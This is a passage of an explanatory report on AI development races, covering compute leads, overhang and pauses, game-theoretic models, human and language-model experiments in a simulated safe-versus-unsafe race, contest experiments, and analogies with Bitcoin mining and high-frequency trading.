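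Astral Codex Ten's figures give an idea of how much safety work a compute lead could allow. The essay estimates that current safety laws and the next round of proposals would each add about 1 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. If compute doubles every three months, that shortens the lead by about three days. Selling advanced chips freely to China could cut the advantage to about two times, shortening the lead by about seven months. But the cost of safety work is a poor measure of how much it slows a developer down. A company that waits two months for test results before starting its next training run loses two months, even if the tests cost very little.

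### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead makes it possible to slow down, but it doesn't give the leader a reason to. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei would use such a lead to gain time, whereas Sacks treats it as something the country could easily lose.

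The earlier models don't settle which response is more likely. In the Tullock contest, a leader with cheaper chips never slows down, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. A country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses takes full precautions but progresses more slowly. When the two are nearly level, both usually race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely harmful. A country that is far ahead may pause because it expects to win anyway.

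The laggard may then race, since the leader's caution gives it a chance to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. Amodei's argument depends on ruling it out, but a wide gap makes it possible even if the laggard is no less afraid of losing than before. The leader can reduce the danger from its own systems by being cautious, but it can't stop a desperate rival from taking risks. The paper is a preprint, and the 15 percent is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers.

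In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a leading company has more influence over the industry's safety practices but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That would be direct evidence that a leader sometimes gives up some of its lead, as the argument requires, though the claim comes from the company's own chief executive. He now wants legislation that includes speed limits, which suggests he doesn't think leads and good intentions are enough.

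### The history of compute overhang

Developers may also be unable or unwilling to use their chips to train the most capable models they could. The compute then builds up, and capability can jump when someone uses it. People call this a compute overhang or hardware overhang.

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what could happen if computers keep getting cheaper but human-level AI has to wait for a discovery in software. When someone makes that discovery, there may be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies of the AI at once, or to run them much faster than people can think. If hardware were the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI would need an enormous computer, and people would have time to adjust while factories built more hardware.

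The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable. He reasoned that it would leave less time to work out how to control advanced AI, let less skilled groups build it, favour brute-force methods that their users don't fully understand, and make a sudden jump in capability more likely.

These writers worried about cheap hardware because of overhang. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman used overhang as a reason to build powerful AI early. He argued that if developers did so while compute was still scarce, less unused compute would build up and capability would rise more gradually. Society would then have longer to adapt, and researchers could learn about safety from each new system.

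*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, and treats this as evidence that the overhang argument was an excuse for racing.

Building chips doesn't strictly contradict Altman's argument, because an overhang consists of compute that developers aren't using for their most capable AI. A company that buys many more chips and immediately trains on all of them creates no overhang. But the argument works best if the supply of chips grows at the same pace whatever developers do. If an early start attracts money that pays for more chip factories and data centres, more compute will be available when somebody makes a breakthrough or a pause begins. Altman's spending therefore weakens the claim that starting early makes progress more gradual.

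*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that using every chip wouldn't prevent a jump. An AI that took up much of the world's compute might soon discover how to run equally capable systems on far less. And when a training run ends, its chips become free to run copies of the new model. Suppose a run uses 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, and one copy of the resulting model needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same chips could then run about 116,000 copies at once, even though no chip had been idle the day before.

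Altman's point about learning from new systems has better support. Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or about AI systems acting on their own. He thinks researchers can learn about these things from today's models. But this is a reason to slow down once such models exist, which Amodei wants to do.

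### What stored compute does to a pause

A pause in AI development creates an overhang if developers keep adding chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling time of about six months for the compute in the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022, and Gan assumes the same rate for the future. If developers' total compute grows at that rate during a one-year pause, they will have four times as much at the end. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, they will then work twice as fast as before the pause.

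The extra speed lets developers recover much of the lost time. Without a pause, research speed after *t* months is 2^(*t*/12) times its starting level, and the total research done by month *T* is proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1. If developers pause for the first 12 months, the total is proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 2. The table shows when they would reach the same capability with and without the pause.

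| Arrival without a pause | Arrival with a one-year pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Month 36 | Month 38 | 2 months |

A year's pause therefore delays a system by only two months if that system was three years away. Developers that want the benefits of AI give up less by pausing, but the pause achieves little unless they do useful safety work during it. Progress is also faster after the pause. A developer that puts all its stored chips into training can immediately attempt a run four times as large as its last one, without the intermediate models it would otherwise have built and studied.

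In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger begins when capability gets ahead of safety, and developers can quickly use up the safety lead gained during a pause. In the earlier example, capability advances by up to one unit a year and safety by half a unit. If both start level, pausing capability for a year puts safety half a unit ahead. Capability would then take 12 months to catch up at its old top speed, but four months at twice that speed.

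### Whether it makes breaking a pause more tempting

Gan found that growing compute leaves inspectors less time to catch cheating during a pause. If secretly overtaking a rival would take six months of research at the original speed, it would take about three months after a year's pause and six weeks after two years.

Openly abandoning a pause also becomes more attractive. In the earlier numerical example for Fudenberg and Koh's model, doubling the developers' top speed raises the annual hazard at which they prefer pacing together from 5 to 15 percent.

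Stored compute helps honest developers too, by making their threat to retaliate stronger than it was at the start of the pause. If both sides have four times as many chips, a developer that catches its rival cheating can also resume research at twice its old speed, though it can't easily match the progress its rival made in secret. The danger is greater when one side has stored much more compute than the other, because that side could break the pause and keep pulling ahead.

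A pause that covers training but not chips would encourage both sides to stockpile compute, because each would want enough to be competitive when the pause ended or if it failed. Developers could therefore slow down and still compete on how much they spend.

### What limits the jump

Researchers sometimes need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Extra chips let them run more experiments at once, but may not produce any single result much sooner. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on steps that more compute can't shorten, and that four times as much compute halves the rest. The project then takes 75 percent as long, so research is a third faster. With unlimited compute, it would be at most twice as fast. The square-root rule, under which four times as much compute only doubles speed, may already account for some of this delay, so applying both limits in full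 could count it twice.

Compute may also grow more slowly during a pause. Its rapid growth has come largely from rising budgets, and developers would have less reason to spend more if they couldn't train better models. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar only about every two years. If developers kept their stock up to date without increasing its total value, they would have about 41 percent more compute after a year, and research would be about 19 percent faster. The increase could be larger at first, because developers have already ordered chips and signed contracts for data centres that would open during the pause.

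Developers will use at least some of the chips they accumulate, whether to serve customers or for safety research, as in Gan's plan for a late start. Diverting those chips to a sudden burst of training would reduce revenue or interrupt the research.

Better algorithms can accumulate too, which would make the jump larger. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality every 10 to 25 months. If this continued through a year's pause, four times as many chips could do the work that 5.6 to 9.2 times as many would have done before it. Researchers could keep finding such improvements in smaller experiments if the pause covered only large training runs. Restricting those experiments as well would reduce how much progress accumulates.

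## Controlled experiments and simulation games

The models so far assume that developers choose the best response to their rivals. Real people may not, so researchers have studied how people behave in simplified races and contests. None of the experiments described here changes the price or supply of compute. Some test when people give up safety for speed, and others test how much people spend on winning when they have more money.

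### An AI race with people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 of them finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

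In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 points each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won would suffer a setback and lose every point. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers kept their points however unsafe they had been.

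The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
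| Always safe against a rival who is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Expected points for the player described, or for each player where both behave the same way.*

A player whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize with one unsafe move, at little risk. If the rival is always unsafe, a player who is always safe is certain to lose and does slightly worse than one who is also always unsafe, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

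Leaving out the first round, players were unsafe about 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly describes the 10 percent group as safer.) There was no meaningful difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90. They added the 10 percent group later, and about 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

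The rival's previous move was a better predictor of players' choices. In one of the paper's analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose the unsafe one about 70 percent of the time.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out first-round behavior. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, with a larger lead associated with higher odds of another unsafe move. That may be because people who like unsafe moves tend to get ahead by making them. Domingos and Han looked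 for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

Giving both players twice as many steps per round would change nothing in this game, because the prize depends only on who is ahead at the end. Extra steps for one player would create a leader and a laggard. If people act less safely when they fall behind, unequal access to compute could make the laggard more dangerous, as in the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because nobody starts with an advantage.

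The game also leaves out much of what makes racing dangerous, because an unsafe player can harm only itself, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The prize is always 100 points, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more careful if winning mattered less.

### The evolutionary models behind the game

The rules come from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players follow simple strategies and copy others who do better, instead of working out the best choice. A computer simulates a population of these players racing each other and records which strategies spread.

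Suppose the prize, *B*, is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. A safe player needs *W* rounds to finish, while an unsafe player is *s* times as fast but loses everything with probability *p*. The table gives the average prize per round for each player.

| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe player** | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| **Unsafe player** | (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* |

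Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safety spreads only if it also does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe players. Adding up each row shows that this requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If the risk is between them, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful in this range. Below 33 percent, they find that regulation would hold back development that benefits the players.

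Compute could change how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety. If safety work depends mostly on people, faster chips may shorten everything else, so that safety takes up a larger share of the time. When this speed advantage, *s*, rises from 1.5 to 2, unsafe behaviour takes over at risks of up to 83 percent instead of 78. However, the players now prefer everyone to be unsafe at risks between 33 and 50 percent.

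The outcome also depends on how many rounds it takes to reach the prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, with a 60 percent risk, unsafe players dominate when the prize is close, while safe players do better when it is very far away. A distant prize adds little to each round, so players care more about keeping what they earn along the way. If abundant compute let developers reach the prize with fewer products in between, it would favour unsafe development. If they released the same products in the same order, only faster, neither the number of rounds nor the result would change.

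Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, changed who competes with whom. In the original model, any player can meet any other. Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. The players differ in their number of rivals, not in compute, so this result doesn't mean that concentrating chips in a few companies would make them safer.

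Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their own experiment. With its main settings, the model predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. People's choices showed no such sharp drop. The model came closer to their behaviour only when its players responded much less to their earnings and changed their rules at random more often. The thresholds in these models are therefore a poor guide to when people will become careful.

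### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the two-player game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Domingos and Han also worked on this study. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and small, cheap models such as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
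|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

These averages hide large differences in how the models played. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every level. The researchers sorted the games by 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, while most models kept to a few. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

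Pham and colleagues also told some models what attitude to take toward risk. Switching from the most cautious attitude to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's behavior in a gambling task before the race, however, barely predicted how unsafe their choices would be.

GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results give little support to the idea that every additional competitor makes the others less safe, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. The payoffs changed with the number of players, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

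It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. A model can therefore state the rules correctly but choose moves without being able to predict their effects. The seven may have understood more, but their choices are not good evidence of what the people running AI companies would do.

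### Contests in which people have more to spend

Economists have run many laboratory versions of the Tullock contest. Each participant gets tokens and bids some of them for a prize, and everyone loses the tokens they bid whether or not they win. These experiments measure racing only as spending, because the participants have no safety work to skip.

In *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) gave students different budgets for the same contest. Groups of three competed for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. In theory, each student should bid 40 tokens whether the budget is 90, 180 or 540, because a larger budget doesn't make the prize more valuable or a bid more effective.

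| Budget per round | Average bid | Amount above the predicted 40 | Group's total bids as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens | 46.4 | 16% | 77% |
| 180 tokens | 69.5 | 74% | 116% |
| 540 tokens | 45.9 | 15% | 76% |
| 180 tokens, plus a single payment of 360 | 46.6 | 17% | 78% |

Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 tokens raised bids by half. This was partly because the smaller budget capped bids at 90 tokens, and 29 percent of bids in the 180-token group were above that. The 180-token group's bids added up to more than the prize was worth, so its members lost money on the contest on average.

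Tripling the budget again brought bids back down. Baik and colleagues suggest that people with 540 tokens already felt rich, so winning another 180 mattered less to them. To test this, they gave another group 180 tokens per round and a single payment of 360 tokens that it couldn't bid. This group's bids were about as low as those of the 540-token group, which is consistent with the explanation. However, people who took more risks in a separate gambling task didn't bid differently, which fits poorly with an explanation based on attitudes to risk.

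Extra money may calm an AI developer less than it calmed these students. A student with an extra £10.80, the value of the 360 tokens, may care less about a prize, but an AI developer's investors usually want more profit however much the company already has. A developer that can barely pay for its next training run might still respond like someone moving from 90 tokens to 180.

How people receive their money also matters. In *Endowment Effects in Contests*, Price and Sheremeta (2011) had groups of four students compete for 120 francs, an experimental currency, in each of 30 rounds. Some students got 120 francs to bid each round. The others got 600 francs at the start, which was worth the same because only five rounds counted towards their pay. Nobody could bid more than 120 francs in a round.

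The predicted bid was 22.5 francs whether students had a budget for each round or a single sum. Students with a budget for each round bid 42.8 francs on average, and those with a single sum bid 52.2, more than twice the prediction. Bids fell as students gained experience but were still above the prediction in the last round.

The two experiments probably found opposite effects of a large single payment because people could bid with it in only one of them. In Baik and colleagues' experiment, the payment lowered bids, but it came on top of a budget for each round and people couldn't spend it on the contest. In the other experiment, it was the only money people had to bid with, and it raised bids. By analogy, a large reserve of cash or chips might make a developer compete harder if it can use the reserve in the race. Price and Sheremeta similarly suggest that companies with a lot of spare cash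 may be more likely to waste it.

Comparisons across many experiments don't settle the effect of budgets. Sheremeta (2013) found that people overbid more when their budgets were larger relative to the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed the same data with a different statistical model in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. Baik and colleagues report that this reanalysis found that overbidding first rises with the budget and then falls, as it did in the 2019 experiment.

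Cheaper compute differs from a larger budget. In the basic Tullock contest, a fall in the price of compute leaves spending unchanged, but a company that has always bought as many chips as its budget allows might respond as if its budget had grown. An experiment could test this directly by selling entries in the same lottery at two prices, with identical budgets and prizes, and comparing total spending.

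### From individuals to companies

People overbid partly because they like winning. At the end of Price and Sheremeta's experiment, students could bid for a prize worth nothing, and almost half did. About a fifth bid more than 30 francs (50 cents). Those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more in the earlier rounds. If the people running AI companies also like winning, they could race harder than their profits justify, and shrinking the commercial prize might not be enough to stop them.

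Companies make decisions differently from a student working alone, though. Price and Sheremeta cite an earlier experiment in which groups bid less than individuals. Boards and investors might similarly restrain a developer, or push it harder if they are impatient. The type of contest also matters. People overbid less in tournaments that rank competitors by performance than in contests where bids buy a chance of winning, according to the review of earlier work in *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*.

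Role-playing games are closer to real negotiations. In Intelligence Rising, players act as AI companies and governments and can talk and make deals, unlike the players in Domingos and Han's experiment. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues discuss the game in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). A game like this can reveal strategies that nobody thought to include in a formal model. It is less useful for measuring the effect of compute, because the players, their deals and the course of events differ between sessions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run many sessions with the same rules and starting positions, changing only how much compute the players get or what they pay for it.

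## Other contests in which computing or speed became cheaper

The price of effort never varied in the laboratory contests, but it has changed in some markets. In Bitcoin mining and high-frequency trading, companies use computers to compete for a prize, and a unit of computing or speed has become far cheaper. In this section, "abundant" means cheaper per unit, and "racing" means spending and speed.

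### How Bitcoin mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of payments and adds new ones in batches called blocks. To add a block, a computer called a miner combines the new payments with an arbitrary number and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the result is below a target, the miner wins newly created coins and the fees attached to the payments. If not, it changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

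A failed guess doesn't change the odds of the next one, so a miner that makes 10 percent of all guesses wins about 10 percent of the blocks. This is almost exactly a Tullock contest. The hash rate is the number of guesses all miners make per second.

The reward began at 50 coins per block in 2009 and halves about every four years. It has been 3.125 coins since April 2024. More computing doesn't produce more coins, because Bitcoin's software resets the target after every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes. If miners double the hash rate, blocks arrive every five minutes and the next 2,016 take one week instead of two. The target then halves, so blocks again arrive every ten minutes and miners make twice as many guesses for the same reward.

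A miner still gains from having better chips than its rivals. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) points out that improving energy efficiency by even 1 percent could save thousands of dollars in electricity. But once every miner has them, the mining target adjusts and the advantage disappears.

### What miners did with better chips

The best mining machine of March 2020 used 30 joules of energy per trillion guesses, compared with about 265,000 joules for a good graphics card in 2009. Song and Aste (2020), in *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased*, set this improvement against the growth in computing. Miners went from about 10¹⁵ guesses a day in September 2010 to 10²⁵ in May 2020, a ten-billion-fold increase. Energy use therefore rose about a million-fold, even though each guess needed almost 9,000 times less energy. (The paper's abstract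 gives a ten-million-fold increase, but its own efficiency figures imply about one million.)

Despite the paper's title, the cost in dollars rose from about $3 a day in 2010 to more than $4 million a day in early 2020. These are minimum estimates, because Song and Aste assume that every miner has the most efficient machine on sale and pays no more for energy than the price of oil. The cost averaged 0.14 percent of the value of payments made in Bitcoin over the decade, and that percentage showed no trend.

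Song and Aste attribute this stability to the need for security. If mining were too cheap, someone could buy enough computing power to rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice. That gives Bitcoin's users a good reason to want expensive mining, but it doesn't explain why individual miners pay for it. Miners buy machines they expect to earn more than they cost, and the coins they could win became far more valuable over the same decade.

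The table extends the comparison to more recent years. The electricity estimates for 2021 and 2022 come from Neumueller (2023), *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, which revises an index kept by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The 2024 estimate comes from a University of Cambridge survey, and the 2025 estimate is a preliminary result from the survey's successor, reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Revenue is the number of new coins multiplied by their approximate market price, excluding fees.

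| | Hash rate (10¹⁸ guesses per second) | Electricity per year | Energy per trillion guesses | Revenue per year | Electricity cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150 | 89 TWh | 68 joules | $15 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | 220 | 95.5 TWh | 50 joules | $9 billion | 52% |
| June 2024 | 600 | 138 TWh | 26 joules | $11 billion | 64% |
| December 2025 | 1,050 | 190 TWh | 21 joules | $15 billion | 65% |

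*Hash rates and revenues are rounded. The last column assumes that electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Cambridge index's default. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.*

Revenue was about the same in December 2025 as in 2021. Miners used less than a third as much energy per guess, but they made seven times as many guesses, so they used more than twice as much electricity. Better chips therefore led to more computing and didn't reduce spending on electricity.

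Electricity spending rose relative to revenue, which the basic contest model doesn't predict. This is probably because miners in 2021 couldn't expand as fast as they wanted. The price of Bitcoin was high, but China banned mining that year, and Neumueller describes new machines sitting in warehouses because data centres had no room for them. Miners that were already running made unusually large profits until others could plug in their machines.

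The last two rows fit the theory better. Between June 2024 and December 2025, revenue rose by about 35 percent and electricity use by 38 percent. The match is partly luck, because Bitcoin's price can move by 20 percent within weeks, while miners need months to install machines.

These figures have other weaknesses. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the index assumes that miners run only profitable machines, so it already assumes some of the link between revenue and electricity that one would want to test. For example, Neumueller's estimate that the average machine became about 40 percent less efficient between October 2020 and February 2021 results from the index's assumption that high profits bring old machines back into use. The later figures come from surveys of companies with roughly half of the world's hash rate, and those companies may not be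 typical. None of the figures include the cost of the machines.

### From miners to AI developers

Cryptocurrency miners and AI developers both buy chips partly to keep up with their rivals. A miner that keeps its old machines while everyone else upgrades wins fewer blocks, just as an AI developer that doesn't expand may fall behind.

AI research differs from Bitcoin mining because it can create products that people will pay for, whereas seven times as much mining produced no extra coins. If the prize grows with compute, cheaper chips can increase spending as well as speed, as they did in the extension of Corchón's model. Judging from Bitcoin may therefore underestimate how much cheaper compute increases spending in the AI race.

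Bitcoin mining can't show how cheaper computing affects the speed of AI development, because Bitcoin's difficulty target adjusts to cancel any increase in the pace of mining, and nothing similar happens in AI.

Miners also never have a lead to protect. A miner that has won ten blocks in a row has the same chance of winning the next one as any other miner with the same machines, so no miner can fall too far behind to catch up or get far enough ahead to relax. By contrast, AI developers use revenue from today's models to help fund the next ones, and increasingly use today's models to help build them.

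Finally, mining chips can only mine, while an AI developer can move its chips from research to serving customers. A miner can reuse only its buildings and electricity supply. About 10 percent of the miners in the latest Cambridge survey had already moved some of their electricity to AI or similar computing, according to TheEnergyMag. When a developer uses another chip to compete in research, it gives up the chance to serve customers with that chip. This tradeoff may restrain developers in a way that miners don't experience.

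### The race for speed in financial markets

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Some watch a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of the futures contract jumps, the fund's price should soon follow, but for a moment somebody is still offering to sell shares of the fund at the old price.

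Suppose a trader has offered to sell 1,000 shares at $100 each, and the shares are now worth $100.05. The first trader to accept the offer makes $50 at almost no risk, while the seller rushes to cancel it. Economists call this kind of trade latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this pair of products from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded barely changed, and the number of opportunities depended on how much prices moved rather than on how fast traders were. The paper estimated the total profit available from this trade at about $75 million a year.

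Over those years, traders became more than ten times as fast, but the opportunities did not run out. A connection fast enough to win in 2005 would have been cheap by 2011 but would have lost nearly every race. Being the fastest remained expensive. Budish and colleagues give the example of a new cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

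### Why the market's rules sustain the race

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive. Even if ten traders with identical equipment see the news at the same instant, the trader whose order is processed first takes the whole profit. Budish and colleagues argue that this rule creates the profit from being first, which gives traders a reason to pay for speed.

In their model, the size of the prize depends on how often and how far prices jump, not on what speed costs. Traders keep joining the race until their combined spending on speed equals the prize. If the prize is $75 million a year and the fastest equipment costs each trader $15 million a year, five traders join. If that cost halves, ten join, and together they still spend $75 million.

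The result is the same as in the Tullock contest with free entry, except that cheaper speed attracts more competitors instead of making each one buy more speed. Ordinary investors pay for this competition. Traders who offer to buy and sell know that faster rivals will sometimes trade at an outdated price before they can change it, so they charge everyone a little more to cover the losses.

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. A trader who is 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster would then gain an advantage only if news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the period, which happens about 1 time in 20,000. Otherwise, everyone's orders enter the same auction, and traders must compete by offering a better price.

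### How large the race became

The 2015 paper covered one pair of products. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the race more widely, using all the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike most market data, which record only successful orders, these messages included orders and cancellations that arrived too late, so the researchers could see who had lost.

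Traders raced about 537 times a day over the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds and earned about £2. The races accounted for around a fifth of all trading. Extrapolating from London, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage in shares is worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. This is the amount traders compete for, and the study doesn't measure how much they spend on speed.

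Six companies won 82 percent of the races. Cheap equipment had not added many newcomers to the leading group, even though the basic model allows more competitors when speed costs less. This resembles the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe in AI, where falling costs let small developers do more but not catch up with the largest ones. But the London data cover only nine weeks, so they can't show whether the leading group was growing or shrinking.

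Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 percent. Under their other definitions of a race, the figure ranges from 7 to 42 percent. They derive these numbers from trading under the existing rules, not from an exchange that switched to batch auctions.

Exchanges have mostly considered a smaller change, called a speed bump, which delays some messages. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals between 2015 and 2019, including ones from the Investors' Exchange in the United States and the London Metal Exchange. Delaying every message by the same amount still leaves the fastest trader first, so to weaken the race, a speed bump has to delay traders trying to accept an old price more than those trying to cancel it. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading but haven't reached a broad consensus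 on which rules to adopt.

### From traders to AI developers

The trading race supports the view that competition depends on the prize. Traders kept racing when speed became cheaper, and Budish and colleagues propose to slow them down by making a small lead worthless. Gan's model supports the same view for AI, since the chance of catastrophe falls sharply when the prize no longer depends on speed.

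A small lead is probably worth much less in AI than in trading. A trader who is 5 microseconds late gets nothing, while a developer that releases its model a month late can still sell it. In Gan's main scenario, even a month's head start barely improves a developer's chance of winning. A late developer could lose much more if being first let a rival automate its own research or lock in customers, but nobody knows how likely that is.

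An exchange can also change the rules for everyone who trades on it. No organisation has similar power over AI developers in every country. Even a government that could set the rules at home would struggle to remove the rewards for arriving first, because they come from customers, investors and rival states.

Traders run hundreds of races a day, so they can learn quickly what an extra microsecond is worth. AI developers have far fewer chances to learn what a lead is worth, and may overestimate it.

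Neither contest provides evidence about the most dangerous kind of racing, because miners and traders have no equivalent of the safety research that an AI developer might cut to save time, and no competitor's haste can destroy the whole industry. Mining does harm outsiders. TheEnergyMag reports that mining's estimated emissions rose from about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 48 million in the 18 months to December 2025. But those emissions don't end miners' profits, so miners have no selfish reason to slow down, whereas AI developers that fear a catastrophe do.

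Both cases can help test the prediction that when an input gets cheaper and the prize stays the same, competitors use more of the input instead of spending less. As predicted, miners used more electricity, even as their chips improved. Traders bought more speed, but without figures for their spending, it is impossible to check whether they spent less.

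## How racing is measured

Bitcoin's hash rate roughly indicates how hard miners are competing. AI has no equivalent measure, because nobody can observe how a developer would behave without rivals. People instead use indirect signs, such as how often the lead changes and how long companies test their models.

Most of these signs would also change if AI technology improved without any rivalry. This makes it hard to measure how compute affects racing, because more chips speed up development whether or not developers feel more pressure. If developers release new models more often after chips become cheaper, they may be racing harder, or they may just have more compute.

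### How often the lead changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has results from at least four of these benchmarks. To measure how quickly new models take the lead, Epoch AI finds each model that outscored all earlier models on release and counts the days until another model outscored it.

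OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top spot for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI reports that 17 models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as 17 changes of lead and suggests that competition has become much fiercer.

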